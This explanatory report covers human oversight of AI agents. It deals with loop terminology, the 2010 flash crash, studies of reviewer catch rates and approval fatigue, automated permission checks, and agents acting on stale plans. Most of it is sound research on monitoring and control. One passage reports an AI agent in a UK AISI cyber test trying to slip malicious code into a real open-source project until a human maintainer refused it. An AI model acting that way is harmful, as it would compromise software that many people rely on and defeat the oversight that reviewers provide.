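# Human oversight and full autonomy in AI systems: what is lost when people leave the loop, and what it takes to replace them

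## What a person in the loop does, and what it means to take the person out

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a web browser or a payment system. Human oversight of an agent means that people approve its steps, watch it work or review what it has done. An agent runs with full autonomy when nobody approves or watches the individual steps. Engineers had to choose between human oversight and full autonomy for autopilots, spacecraft and trading programs long before AI agents existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work.

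People who use AI agents now routinely choose whether to keep a person in the loop. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that its coding agent would by default stop asking subscribers on its individual and team plans to approve each action. Software now reviews the actions instead, allowing those it classes as safe and blocking those it classes as risky. To judge such a change, we need to know what the person was contributing.

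### Where a person can stand

An agent works in a cycle. It observes by reading a file, a web page or the output of its last command. It plans by having the model work out the next step, or a list of steps, from the request and what it has observed. Then it acts by calling a tool, and the result becomes the next observation. The cycle repeats until the agent finishes or gets stuck, or until someone stops it.

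Take a case from inside Anthropic. Someone asked Claude, the company's model, to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude reached for a cloud-computing role that carries full administrative control of the account. A person could meet this mistake at four points:

- Someone who approves the plan before anything runs will see the mistake, if the plan names the role.
- Someone who approves each action sees the exact command, and the command waits for an answer.
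- Someone who watches the agent sees the command go by and can interrupt, though perhaps only after the role is in place.
- Someone who reads the log a week later can withdraw the role, but cannot withdraw whatever its holder did with it in the meantime.

In the event an automated check caught the mismatch before the command ran.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission prompts. Anthropic takes the low figure as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. It also grants that most prompts probably concern routine, safe commands, and an approval rate alone cannot show how many dangerous commands users approve.

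People change how they oversee an agent as they gain experience with it. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed millions of interactions from before the default changed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to watching the work. That is plausible, but a higher interruption rate does not show that people interrupt at the right moments.

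Of the tool calls made through the interface that other companies use to build on Anthropic's models, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common on more complex tasks, falling from 87% of calls on the simplest to 67% on the most complex. These figures are rough because Claude did the classifying and judged each call in isolation.

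### In, on and out of the loop

The usual names for these arrangements refer to a "loop", meaning the cycle in which a system makes and carries out decisions. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds the phrase in a 1965 review for NASA, whose author, M.J. Pedelty, divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. In 2012 Human Rights Watch used a three-way version for weapons: robots that fire only on a human command, robots that a human operator can override, and robots that fire with no human input at all. Applied to AI agents, the three arrangements are:

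- Human in the loop: an action waits until a person approves it.
- Human on the loop: the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene.
- Human out of the loop, or fully autonomous: nobody approves or watches individual actions. People may still review the results later, which *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, lists separately as "after-the-loop".

A person on the loop is useful only if they have time to act. The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* makes this point about systems that will often move too fast for a person to intervene effectively.

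DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Department of Defense to stop using these terms. He objects that which label applies depends on which task one treats as the loop. His example is adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. A driver who steers and decides when to switch the system on is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but on the loop if the task is keeping speed and distance. He also objects that the terms set no threshold for the quality of the involvement, so a person who approves without reading still counts as in the loop.

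Both objections are fair. We can easily answer the first by specifying which decision the loop contains. For AI agents, the individual action is a sensible choice. By that definition, a user who writes a careful request in the evening and reads the result in the morning was out of the loop all night. A definition can't resolve the second objection, because the quality of a person's review has to be measured.

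*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces finer scales to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles. It adopts a five-level scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which names each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Feng and colleagues illustrate all five with the same agent, the same tools and the same request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An operator does the planning while the agent suggests search terms. A collaborator divides the work with the agent and can take over the agent's share at any time. A consultant gives preferences when the agent asks for them, but the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it needs approval in specified risky situations,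 and an observer can only monitor.

An approver in this sense is in the loop for some actions and out of it for others, so one label cannot describe the whole session. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) cites a similar complaint from a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The task force wanted the Pentagon to stop debating levels of autonomy, because a mission consists of many changing functions, several running at once, and each can be assigned to a person or a computer.

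### Able to cope, free to act

The word "autonomous" is ambiguous in a second way, which has practical consequences. Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish self-sufficiency, a system's ability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A system can have a lot of one without having much of the other.

The operators of NASA's early Mars rovers did not fully use the rovers' ability to act alone. Failure would have had serious consequences and NASA did not fully trust the rovers, so a sizeable team of engineers managed them in detail. Bradshaw and colleagues use the term under-reliance for cases like this, where people do not leave a machine free to act even though it could cope. The reverse error is over-trust, where people let a machine act freely in a situation beyond its abilities.

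Feng and colleagues draw a related distinction in software design, between an agent's autonomy and its capability. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user, and they treat it as a choice that developers make. For example, an agent that can only call a calculator may run unsupervised in the background all day, while a far more capable one may have to consult its user before every step.

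Anthropic's usage data may show under-reliance on AI agents. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, and Anthropic concludes that the models could already handle more autonomy than people were giving them. The inference is indirect, because the length of a turn measures how long people leave an agent alone and is only weak evidence of how well the agent works on its own.

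Taking the person out of the loop makes a system more self-directed but does not by itself make it more self-sufficient, so whatever the person supplied must now come from somewhere else. Self-sufficiency also depends on the situation. A household thermostat works very well on its own, but Bradshaw and colleagues note that it was not designed to serve as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. They also argue that even very capable machines need to be designed to work alongside people.

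### The safety nets a person supplies

A safety net is anything that can stop or limit harm after the system makes a mistake. A person in the loop provides at least six, some of which work even when the person is not especially good at the job.

1. A fresh look at current conditions. A plan rests on what the agent saw when it made the plan, and the facts may have changed since. In one long session inside Anthropic, Claude queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs still in progress on hundreds of processors. An automated check flagged the commands; an engineer who glanced at the cluster first would also have seen the jobs running.

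2. Knowledge the system was never given. When people interrupt Claude Code, the most common reason, at 32% of interruptions, is to supply missing technical context or a correction. A developer may know, for instance, that a customer still depends on a file that looks unused.

3. A check of what the requester meant. The administrator role in the billing case would have let its holder read the bills, so in a literal sense it met the request. Anyone who knew why the request said "read-only" would have refused it.

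4. Delay, which limits how fast harm can grow. Suppose an agent issues a wrong refund every second. In an hour it issues 3,600. If each refund must wait 30 seconds for a person to click, the total is at most 120, and that holds even if the person approves every single one.

5. Errors of a different kind from the machine's. A language model may cite a report that does not exist, which a person discovers by trying to open it. The same person, copying 300 figures by hand, will probably transpose a few digits where software would not.

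6. The ability to stop and improvise. A clerk whose payment system starts rejecting valid accounts can halt the run, telephone the bank and pay the urgent bills some other way, though no procedure covers the case.

A reviewer can be useful without being better than the machine, because they can catch some of its mistakes. *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (Axios, 2025) reports that Goldman Sachs uses human "checkers" for sensitive workflows, but cautions that people do not always decide better than AI. If an agent makes a harmful mistake in 10 of every 100 tasks and a reviewer misses 3 in 10 mistakes, harmful mistakes get through in 3 of every 100 tasks. This assumes that the reviewer is no more likely to miss the agent's mistakes than other mistakes, an independence that is largely lost when the reviewer relies on the agent's own summary of its work.

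Which of the six safety nets remain depends on the person's role. A person who approves each action can provide all six. A person who only watches still brings knowledge and judgement, but there is no longer a delay, because the system doesn't wait for approval. A person who reviews actions afterwards can repair any damage that is reversible and prevent the same mistake from happening again.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

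One well-documented case lets us compare two very large sales by the same trader, one executed with people taking part and one without. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), released their joint findings on 30 September 2010, available on the CFTC's page *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) carries an edited summary, and *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the central passages.

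At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already held. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company used an algorithm set to target 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Within the previous twelve months, the company had made a sale at least as large by a different method.

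| | Earlier sale | 6 May 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| How the company sold | Manual trading over the course of a day, plus several algorithms | One algorithm |
| What the algorithms took into account | Price, time and volume | Volume only |
| Time for 75,000 contracts | More than 5 hours (the first 75,000) | About 20 minutes |
| Average pace | Under 250 contracts a minute | About 3,750 contracts a minute |

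The volume rule makes sense only if heavy trading means plenty of buyers, which it didn't that afternoon. Much of the trading came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very rapidly and hold little for long. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. They were largely passing the same contracts to one another, and every pass counted as volume. A 9% rule calls for selling 1,800 contracts in the minute after 20,000 change hands, and 9,000 in the minute after 100,000 do. So the algorithm sold faster as the real buyers disappeared. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the firms acting as go-betweens in this market never held more than a net 6,000 contracts between them on that day or the three days before, so they were not going to absorb the 75,000 for sale.

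The E-mini fell about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41 p.m. and then another 1.7% in 15 seconds. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the halt, but no order could execute. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to rise. The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, and it sold the rest by about 2:51 p.m., as prices recovered.

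Nearly every safeguard on the list was missing from the second sale. The algorithm did not recheck the price, the condition that mattered most, as it sold. It had no access to the news about European debt that had unsettled the market since morning. There was no check on whether its selling served the purpose of the order, which was to protect the value of a portfolio. Entering orders by hand no longer slowed the sale, and there was no mix of methods to limit a flaw in one rule to part of it. The algorithm could not stop and try something else. Somebody at the company chose the algorithm and when to use it, so a person was in the loop for that decision but not for each order.

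The comparison is imperfect because the market was already under stress on 6 May, with buy orders for the E-mini down 55% since the early morning. The company also used a different kind of algorithm, and nobody can say how much of the difference came from that rather than from the absence of manual trading. A price limit written into the software might have done much of what a person would have done, and the exchange's five-second halt provided a delay without anyone deciding to impose it. The case is therefore better evidence for the value of such safeguards than for the value of human involvement itself.

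The cause of the crash is also in dispute. The regulators' staffs did not name the seller, but press reports widely identified it as the asset manager Waddell & Reed, as CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) noted. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* quotes the firm's defence that the market normally absorbs trades of that size easily, and that the E-mini had rallied during its sale. The E-mini did rally, but an algorithm that ignored price would have kept selling whether the market rose or fell. The data company Nanex argued that the seller never submitted orders that would execute at once against waiting buyers. However, Kirilenko and colleagues cite evidence from Menkveld and Yueshen that about half its sell orders were market orders, which do execute at once.

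Others have proposed causes besides the seller. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, point to a breakdown in arbitrage, the trading that normally keeps prices in different markets in line. The CFTC (2015) charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulation that contributed to the conditions behind the crash. He admitted adding to an extreme imbalance of orders that day, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). A study co-written by a former SEC commissioner and reported by Fortune (2016) found it "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused the crash. Chilton (2010) had already concluded in *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, that there was no single culprit.

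The argument about delay does not depend on settling all this. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2012) compares the price falls in five crashes with a model's predictions based on the amount sold. The temporary fall in 2010 was larger than predicted, and Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that rapid selling makes such falls worse. The 1929 fall was smaller than predicted, and they think slower selling helped steady prices.

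People did step in elsewhere that afternoon. As the E-mini fell, many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell individual shares had their trading systems pause automatically so that staff could decide what to do. The staff asked whether the prices were a data error, whether exchanges would later cancel the trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Some resumed trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and they could keep up with only a few securities. A significant number withdrew completely. With so few buyers left, some shares traded at a penny, and the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices 60% or more away from where they had stood minutes earlier. The regulators' staffs concluded that one firm's withdrawal might not have affected the market much, but that many firms withdrawing at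 the same time can create a liquidity crisis.

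## How many mistakes human reviewers catch

In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, paid testers missed more than eight in ten of an agent's mistakes. In two other studies from 2026, reviewers missed roughly four in ten and six in ten. The differences between the three studies help explain why people miss mistakes.

The usual measure of a reviewer, human or machine, is the catch rate, the share of dangerous actions the reviewer blocks. It should be read alongside the false positive rate, the share of harmless actions blocked, because a reviewer can catch every dangerous action by blocking everything.

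### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command didn't run even if the tester approved it. Auto mode, the automated check that now replaces most prompts in Claude Code, was tested on the same commands.

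The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. With so many testers, the margin of error on the human figure is only about two percentage points either way, so any serious doubt about it must concern the study's design.

Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

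| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, a human reviewer and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is 76 percentage points more than the human reviewer alone and 0.6 points more than auto mode alone.

The gain is tiny partly because people catch so little in general, and partly because they catch even less of what auto mode misses. Auto mode missed 116 commands, or 11.0%. People missed 86.4% of commands overall, so if the two layers' failures were unrelated, people would have caught about 16 of those 116. They caught 6, or about 5%, leaving 110 that both layers missed.

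If the layers were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred such experiments. This calculation treats every tester's command as a separate case, so the result is less certain if a few commands were used many times. The most likely explanation is that some commands look harmless to both software and people, which would make human reviewers least reliable on the commands the software misses.

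The combined figure is a calculation, because nobody tested the two layers together. People might read a command less carefully if they know software has already approved it, or more carefully if they see only a few prompts a day.

About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the human figures compare different people. Those who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so part of the difference may reflect who was still answering prompts at that point rather than fatigue.

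The experiment has other limits. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and a developer who could lose their own database might read more carefully. The experiment tested only commands whose text makes the danger clear, so it does not measure how often people notice that a reasonable-looking command no longer fits the situation. Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands either side blocked. It was also testing its own product, and used the result to justify changing the default.

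Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, accepts that automated checking is better than constant approval prompts, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He also wants more independent confirmation of the claim that auto mode protects against instructions hidden in the content an agent reads.

### What people do with real prompts

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Nobody has labelled which prompts in ordinary use are dangerous, so we can't calculate from this rate what share of the dangerous ones users catch. If two prompts in 1,000 are dangerous, the 30 that users refuse may include both or neither.

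The 39% rejection rate for plans is not a catch rate either, because people reject plans for many reasons: the plan does too much, uses a tool they dislike, or shows them that they asked for the wrong thing. Most such plans would probably have done no harm. The rate is still good evidence that people read plans and form opinions about them.

Many users have arranged not to see prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because an interpreter will run any code it is given. The experiment may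 overstate how much protection prompts were providing, since users can't catch a command they never see.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched approvals off, which is nicknamed "YOLO mode" because the agent can then do anything without asking. In 31 the prompt showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

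Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, all of which its safety systems had already flagged. An AI model graded the harm in each. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as harmful as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Using real sessions avoids the objection that the testers' project was artificial, but users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

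### Studies in which people did better

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary and 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

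One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They approved 96 of the 238 excessive actions, a catch rate of about 60%. They also approved 94% of the necessary actions, so their false positive rate was about 6%.

This was easier than Anthropic's test because more than a third of the actions were excessive, the study took only about 11 minutes, and the prompts described each action in plain language, including any amount or recipient. The actions were also less clear-cut. Thirty of the 34 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only 7 approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. Some of those approvals were probably not mistakes, because people may welcome help they didn't ask for.

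In Yan's other two groups, people approved many excessive actions even when they were asked about them directly. For 44 people, a model screened the actions first and passed on only the ten it flagged as needing a decision. These included all 7 excessive actions, and people approved 46% of the excessive actions. Another 35 people set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about.

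In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested a harder kind of review. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed an automatic test, and in two it passed the test but contained a hidden defect. The instructions included a warning that the tests covered only basic functions.

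Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

In 65 of the 71 failures, people did more checking than the required test. In 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases people produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in 5 of those they did not recognise what it showed.

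In one task, the agent's code kept a running total of charges but ignored refunds. Testing a charge and an equal refund would reveal the defect, because the total should be zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not. To catch it, a reviewer had to think of the possibility that the code ignored refunds.

| | Anthropic | Yan | Dissanayake and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 1,053 professional testers | 34 people from outside the software industry | 36 people with at least basic Python |
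| What they had to catch | A clearly dangerous command | Actions beyond the user's request | Hidden defects in code |
| How often it came up | Once per session | 7 of 18 actions | 2 of 6 tasks |
| Catch rate | 13.6% | About 60% | 39% |

These studies differ in too many ways to rank the groups. But the study with the most obvious danger had the lowest catch rate, so catch rates evidently depend on more than how hard a danger is to recognise.

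### Fading attention and rare dangers

Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how well people watch for occasional signals. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews this work, beginning with Norman Mackworth's 1948 experiments, in which detection reliably declined after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% within 30 minutes.

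A falling catch rate can mean two different things, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate*. The reviewer may have become worse at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones, or more reluctant to object to anything. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by measuring sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the catch rate, F is the false positive rate, and z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose a reviewer at first blocks 17% of dangerous commands and 2% of harmless ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. Later the reviewer blocks only 5% of dangerous commands. If the reviewer now blocks 0.3% of harmless commands, d′ is still about 1.1, and the reviewer has only become more reluctant to object. If the reviewer still blocks 2% of harmless commands, d′ has fallen to about 0.4, and the reviewer has become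 worse at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones. Without false positive rates, we can't tell which happened to Anthropic's testers.

Klein and Feltmate take seriously a third possibility, that people may stop looking. This may best describe someone approving prompts by reflex. Unlike Mackworth's brief signals, a permission prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it, so people miss it by not reading it rather than by glancing away. This is usually called approval fatigue, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity regard it as a core vulnerability. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the general decline in vigilance one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but its cause is still disputed.

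People miss more targets when targets are rare, and the effect grows with time on the task, according to *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*. In an experiment from the 1960s that Klein and Feltmate describe, people looked for one slightly larger disk in a row of six. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%. When larger disks were more common, people detected a larger share of them but also raised more false alarms. Yan's participants, with 7 excessive actions in 18, were near the top of that range, while a tester who met one dangerous command after 50 harmless ones was at the bottom.

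Dissanayake and colleagues found signs of the same pattern. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a single success may be enough to make people relax. Feedback may help, as it did in Mackworth's experiments. After participants saw their results halfway through, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could also explain the rise.

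### Trusting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists it among several reasons why people oversee agents badly. Another is anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. A permission prompt encourages anchoring because it always shows the agent's choice first.

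A passing test can have the same effect. One of Dissanayake's participants ran the example and the required test and said that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct", even though the instructions had warned against that assumption.

More information does not necessarily help reviewers. In three user studies of an agent that operates a computer, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors when they had a detailed list of the agent's steps. With a redesigned display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

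### Losing track while watching

People who only monitor a system may also lose track of what is going on, which researchers call a loss of situation awareness. The classic experiment is by Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. People did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, software that recommends or makes decisions. As MITRE, a US research organisation, summarises the design, there were five levels of automation:

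- The person decides and acts without help.
- The system makes suggestions, but the person decides and acts.
- The system decides and acts if the person agrees.
- The system decides and acts unless the person vetoes it.
- The system decides and acts, and the person does nothing.

When the expert system then failed, people with less awareness of the situation took longer to make decisions. How much awareness they lost depended on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of this loss was the shift from actively working on a problem to passively taking in information. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes a later experiment with 30 people, who recovered less well from failures when they had played no part in carrying out the task.

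Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 such experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. More automation was associated with better performance while everything worked and worse performance when people had to take over after a failure. The average rank correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1, were about 0.5 for normal operation and −0.3 for taking over. The harm seemed greatest when automation went beyond analysing information to choosing actions, as AI agents do.

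Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* objects that these results may not apply to complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. Those four showed no consistent effect, and the only one that measured taking over after a failure, a study of air traffic controllers, found no effect on it. Jamieson and Skraaning also studied licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator, where more automation made no difference to normal performance and went with better situation awareness.

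The objection is a good one for power stations and control rooms, although a single result on taking over is not enough to show that professionals are immune. The objection is weaker for AI agents, because a typical user of a coding agent or shopping assistant has no licence, simulator training or colleagues on shift, and in those respects is more like the students than the operators.

Mitchell and colleagues also worry that people who hand over their work get less practice at it and may eventually lose the skill to judge it. Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and most of their evidence comes from uses of AI and automation other than agents, so how quickly this happens to people who supervise agents is an open question.

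### A reviewer who stopped the harm

In July 2026, during a cyber test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, but a human maintainer caught the attempt and refused to approve the code. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) concluded that in several cases an agent narrowly failed because of human vigilance, not because of a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

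The maintainer was in a much better position than Anthropic's testers, because the project was real and the code came from a stranger rather than from a tool the maintainer had chosen and grown used to. Those conditions probably favour careful review, but we can't infer from one refusal how often such reviews succeed, because malicious changes that maintainers accept may never be discovered.

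## How a plan comes to run on outdated conditions

The testers in Anthropic's experiment had to spot commands whose text made the danger clear. Often the danger isn't visible in the text, because the command was right when the agent planned it and something has changed since.

Hui, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STT-Arena*, use the example of an agent that has to buy the cheapest available airline ticket. With some times and prices filled in, it goes like this:

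1. The agent reads the facts. At 9:00 flight A costs $210 and flight B costs $230.
2. It derives a plan from them, which is to buy a seat on flight A.
3. Time passes while the agent looks up the traveller's passport details and fills in a form.
4. A fact changes. At 9:20 the price of flight A rises to $260.
5. The step runs anyway, and the traveller pays $30 more than necessary.

The agent's reasoning was sound at 9:00, but by 9:20 flight A no longer cost less than flight B. Flight A's lower price was a precondition of the purchase, a fact that must be true when a step runs for the step to do its job. A plan is stale when its next step depends on a fact that has since changed. The instruction "buy a seat on flight A" records the agent's conclusion but not the comparison behind it, so it looks just as sensible after the price rise as before.

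### Four gaps

Facts can change between reading them and acting on them, between making a plan and carrying out a later step, between one agent's planning and another's use of the plan, and between a person's approval and the execution.

The gap between reading and acting is usually the shortest. An agent may find that 3 p.m. is free in a shared calendar, but a colleague could take the slot before the agent books it. Security researchers call this a "time of check to time of use" problem. In ordinary software, attackers exploit it by swapping a file after a program checks it but before the program uses it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) tested AI agents for the same weakness and found it in 56 of 66 tasks. In a simulated version of the messaging service Slack, the agent took an average of 1.7 seconds between the first call and the second, and the model spent most of that time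 interpreting the first result.

The more steps an agent plans in advance, the longer the delay between planning the later ones and carrying them out. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes an agent that keeps writing queries for a database's old layout after someone has renamed columns or added tables. It also describes the reverse error, in which the agent assumes a change that hasn't happened. For example, after a slow page load, an agent carries on as though it had reached Mark Johnson's profile while the browser still shows another user's, and its next actions affect the wrong person.

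Hui and colleagues built 227 tasks in which a change partway through makes the original plan unworkable. In some of them, the goal becomes unreachable and the agent should tell the user so. The best model they tested, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35% of the tasks. Stronger models have come out since, and the score counts failures of every kind, so it does not measure how often agents follow outdated plans. But they do list continuing from an outdated state as one of three recurring errors, along with misdiagnosing the change and failing to verify the result after adapting.

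When one agent plans and another acts, the second agent receives the plan but not the observations it was based on. This can cause errors even if the second agent's own information is up to date.

An approval can become outdated before the agent acts on it. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that approves the payment of invoice 4711, then puts the vendor on a blocklist before the payment runs. The command has not changed, and the agent is still allowed to make payments. But the company approved the payment on the basis that the vendor was in good standing, which is no longer true.

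### A cancelled order that ships anyway

*Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) gives an example of a handoff between agents that share stored information. A planning agent reads version 3 of a requirement and stores a plan to ship an order. A cancellation then creates version 4 of the requirement, but nothing replaces the plan. A second agent retrieves the latest requirement and the latest plan, which is still the one made from version 3. The agent follows the plan and ships the order, even though it had also retrieved the cancellation.

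A check that the second agent has the newest version of everything would find no fault here. To see the problem, we need to compare three versions of each fact that the action depends on:

- F is the version from which the planner made the plan.
- C is the version that the acting agent holds.
- H is the current version, held by the fact's owner, the one party entitled to change it.

An action has observation currency if C = H for every such fact, meaning that the agent's copies are current. It has derivation currency if F = H for every such fact, meaning that the plan's inputs are current. Neither implies the other:

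| Situation | Plan's version (F) | Agent's version (C) | Owner's version (H) | Observation currency | Derivation currency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything current | 4 | 4 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| The cancelled order | 3 | 4 | 4 | Yes | No |
| New plan, old copy | 4 | 3 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Everything outdated | 3 | 3 | 4 | No | No |

An agent with a new plan and an old copy can still do damage. If version 4 had changed the delivery address instead of cancelling the order, the agent might follow the new plan but print the label from its old copy. When the plan and the copy are both outdated, they agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the problem and somebody has to ask the owner.

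A plan may also depend on a requirement indirectly. If the planner worked from a colleague's review rather than the requirement itself, cancelling the requirement would leave the review unchanged, so checking the plan's immediate input would not reveal the cancellation. A plan can also be bad even when its inputs are current. When Chen and colleagues replayed 30 recorded decisions without changing the requirement, two were wrong.

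The shipping example is hypothetical, but the same thing happened when Chen and colleagues ran 30 workflows without any check on the plans. Only 3 of the acting agents had an outdated requirement, but 28 of the plans were based on the initial requirement. In 15 of those runs, the agent had the revised requirement and still took the wrong action. Chen and colleagues devised their measure of plan staleness after looking at these runs, so they treat the numbers as a reason to run a controlled test.

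In that test, the requirement changed once, after the planning and before the action, in 30 tasks involving reservations, orders and software deployment. Agents that wrote their action first and fetched the newest requirement afterwards got all 30 wrong, which was almost inevitable in that order. In another version, the acting agent received the new requirement before choosing its action. It adapted correctly in 28 of 30 tasks, but an auditing agent that was still reading the old state then undid the correct actions, and none of the tasks ended correctly. A second reviewer with stale information can thus make things worse. All the agents ran on one fairly small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, so stronger models may do better. Chen and colleagues also built a system, PlanFence, that checks a plan's inputs before the action runs.

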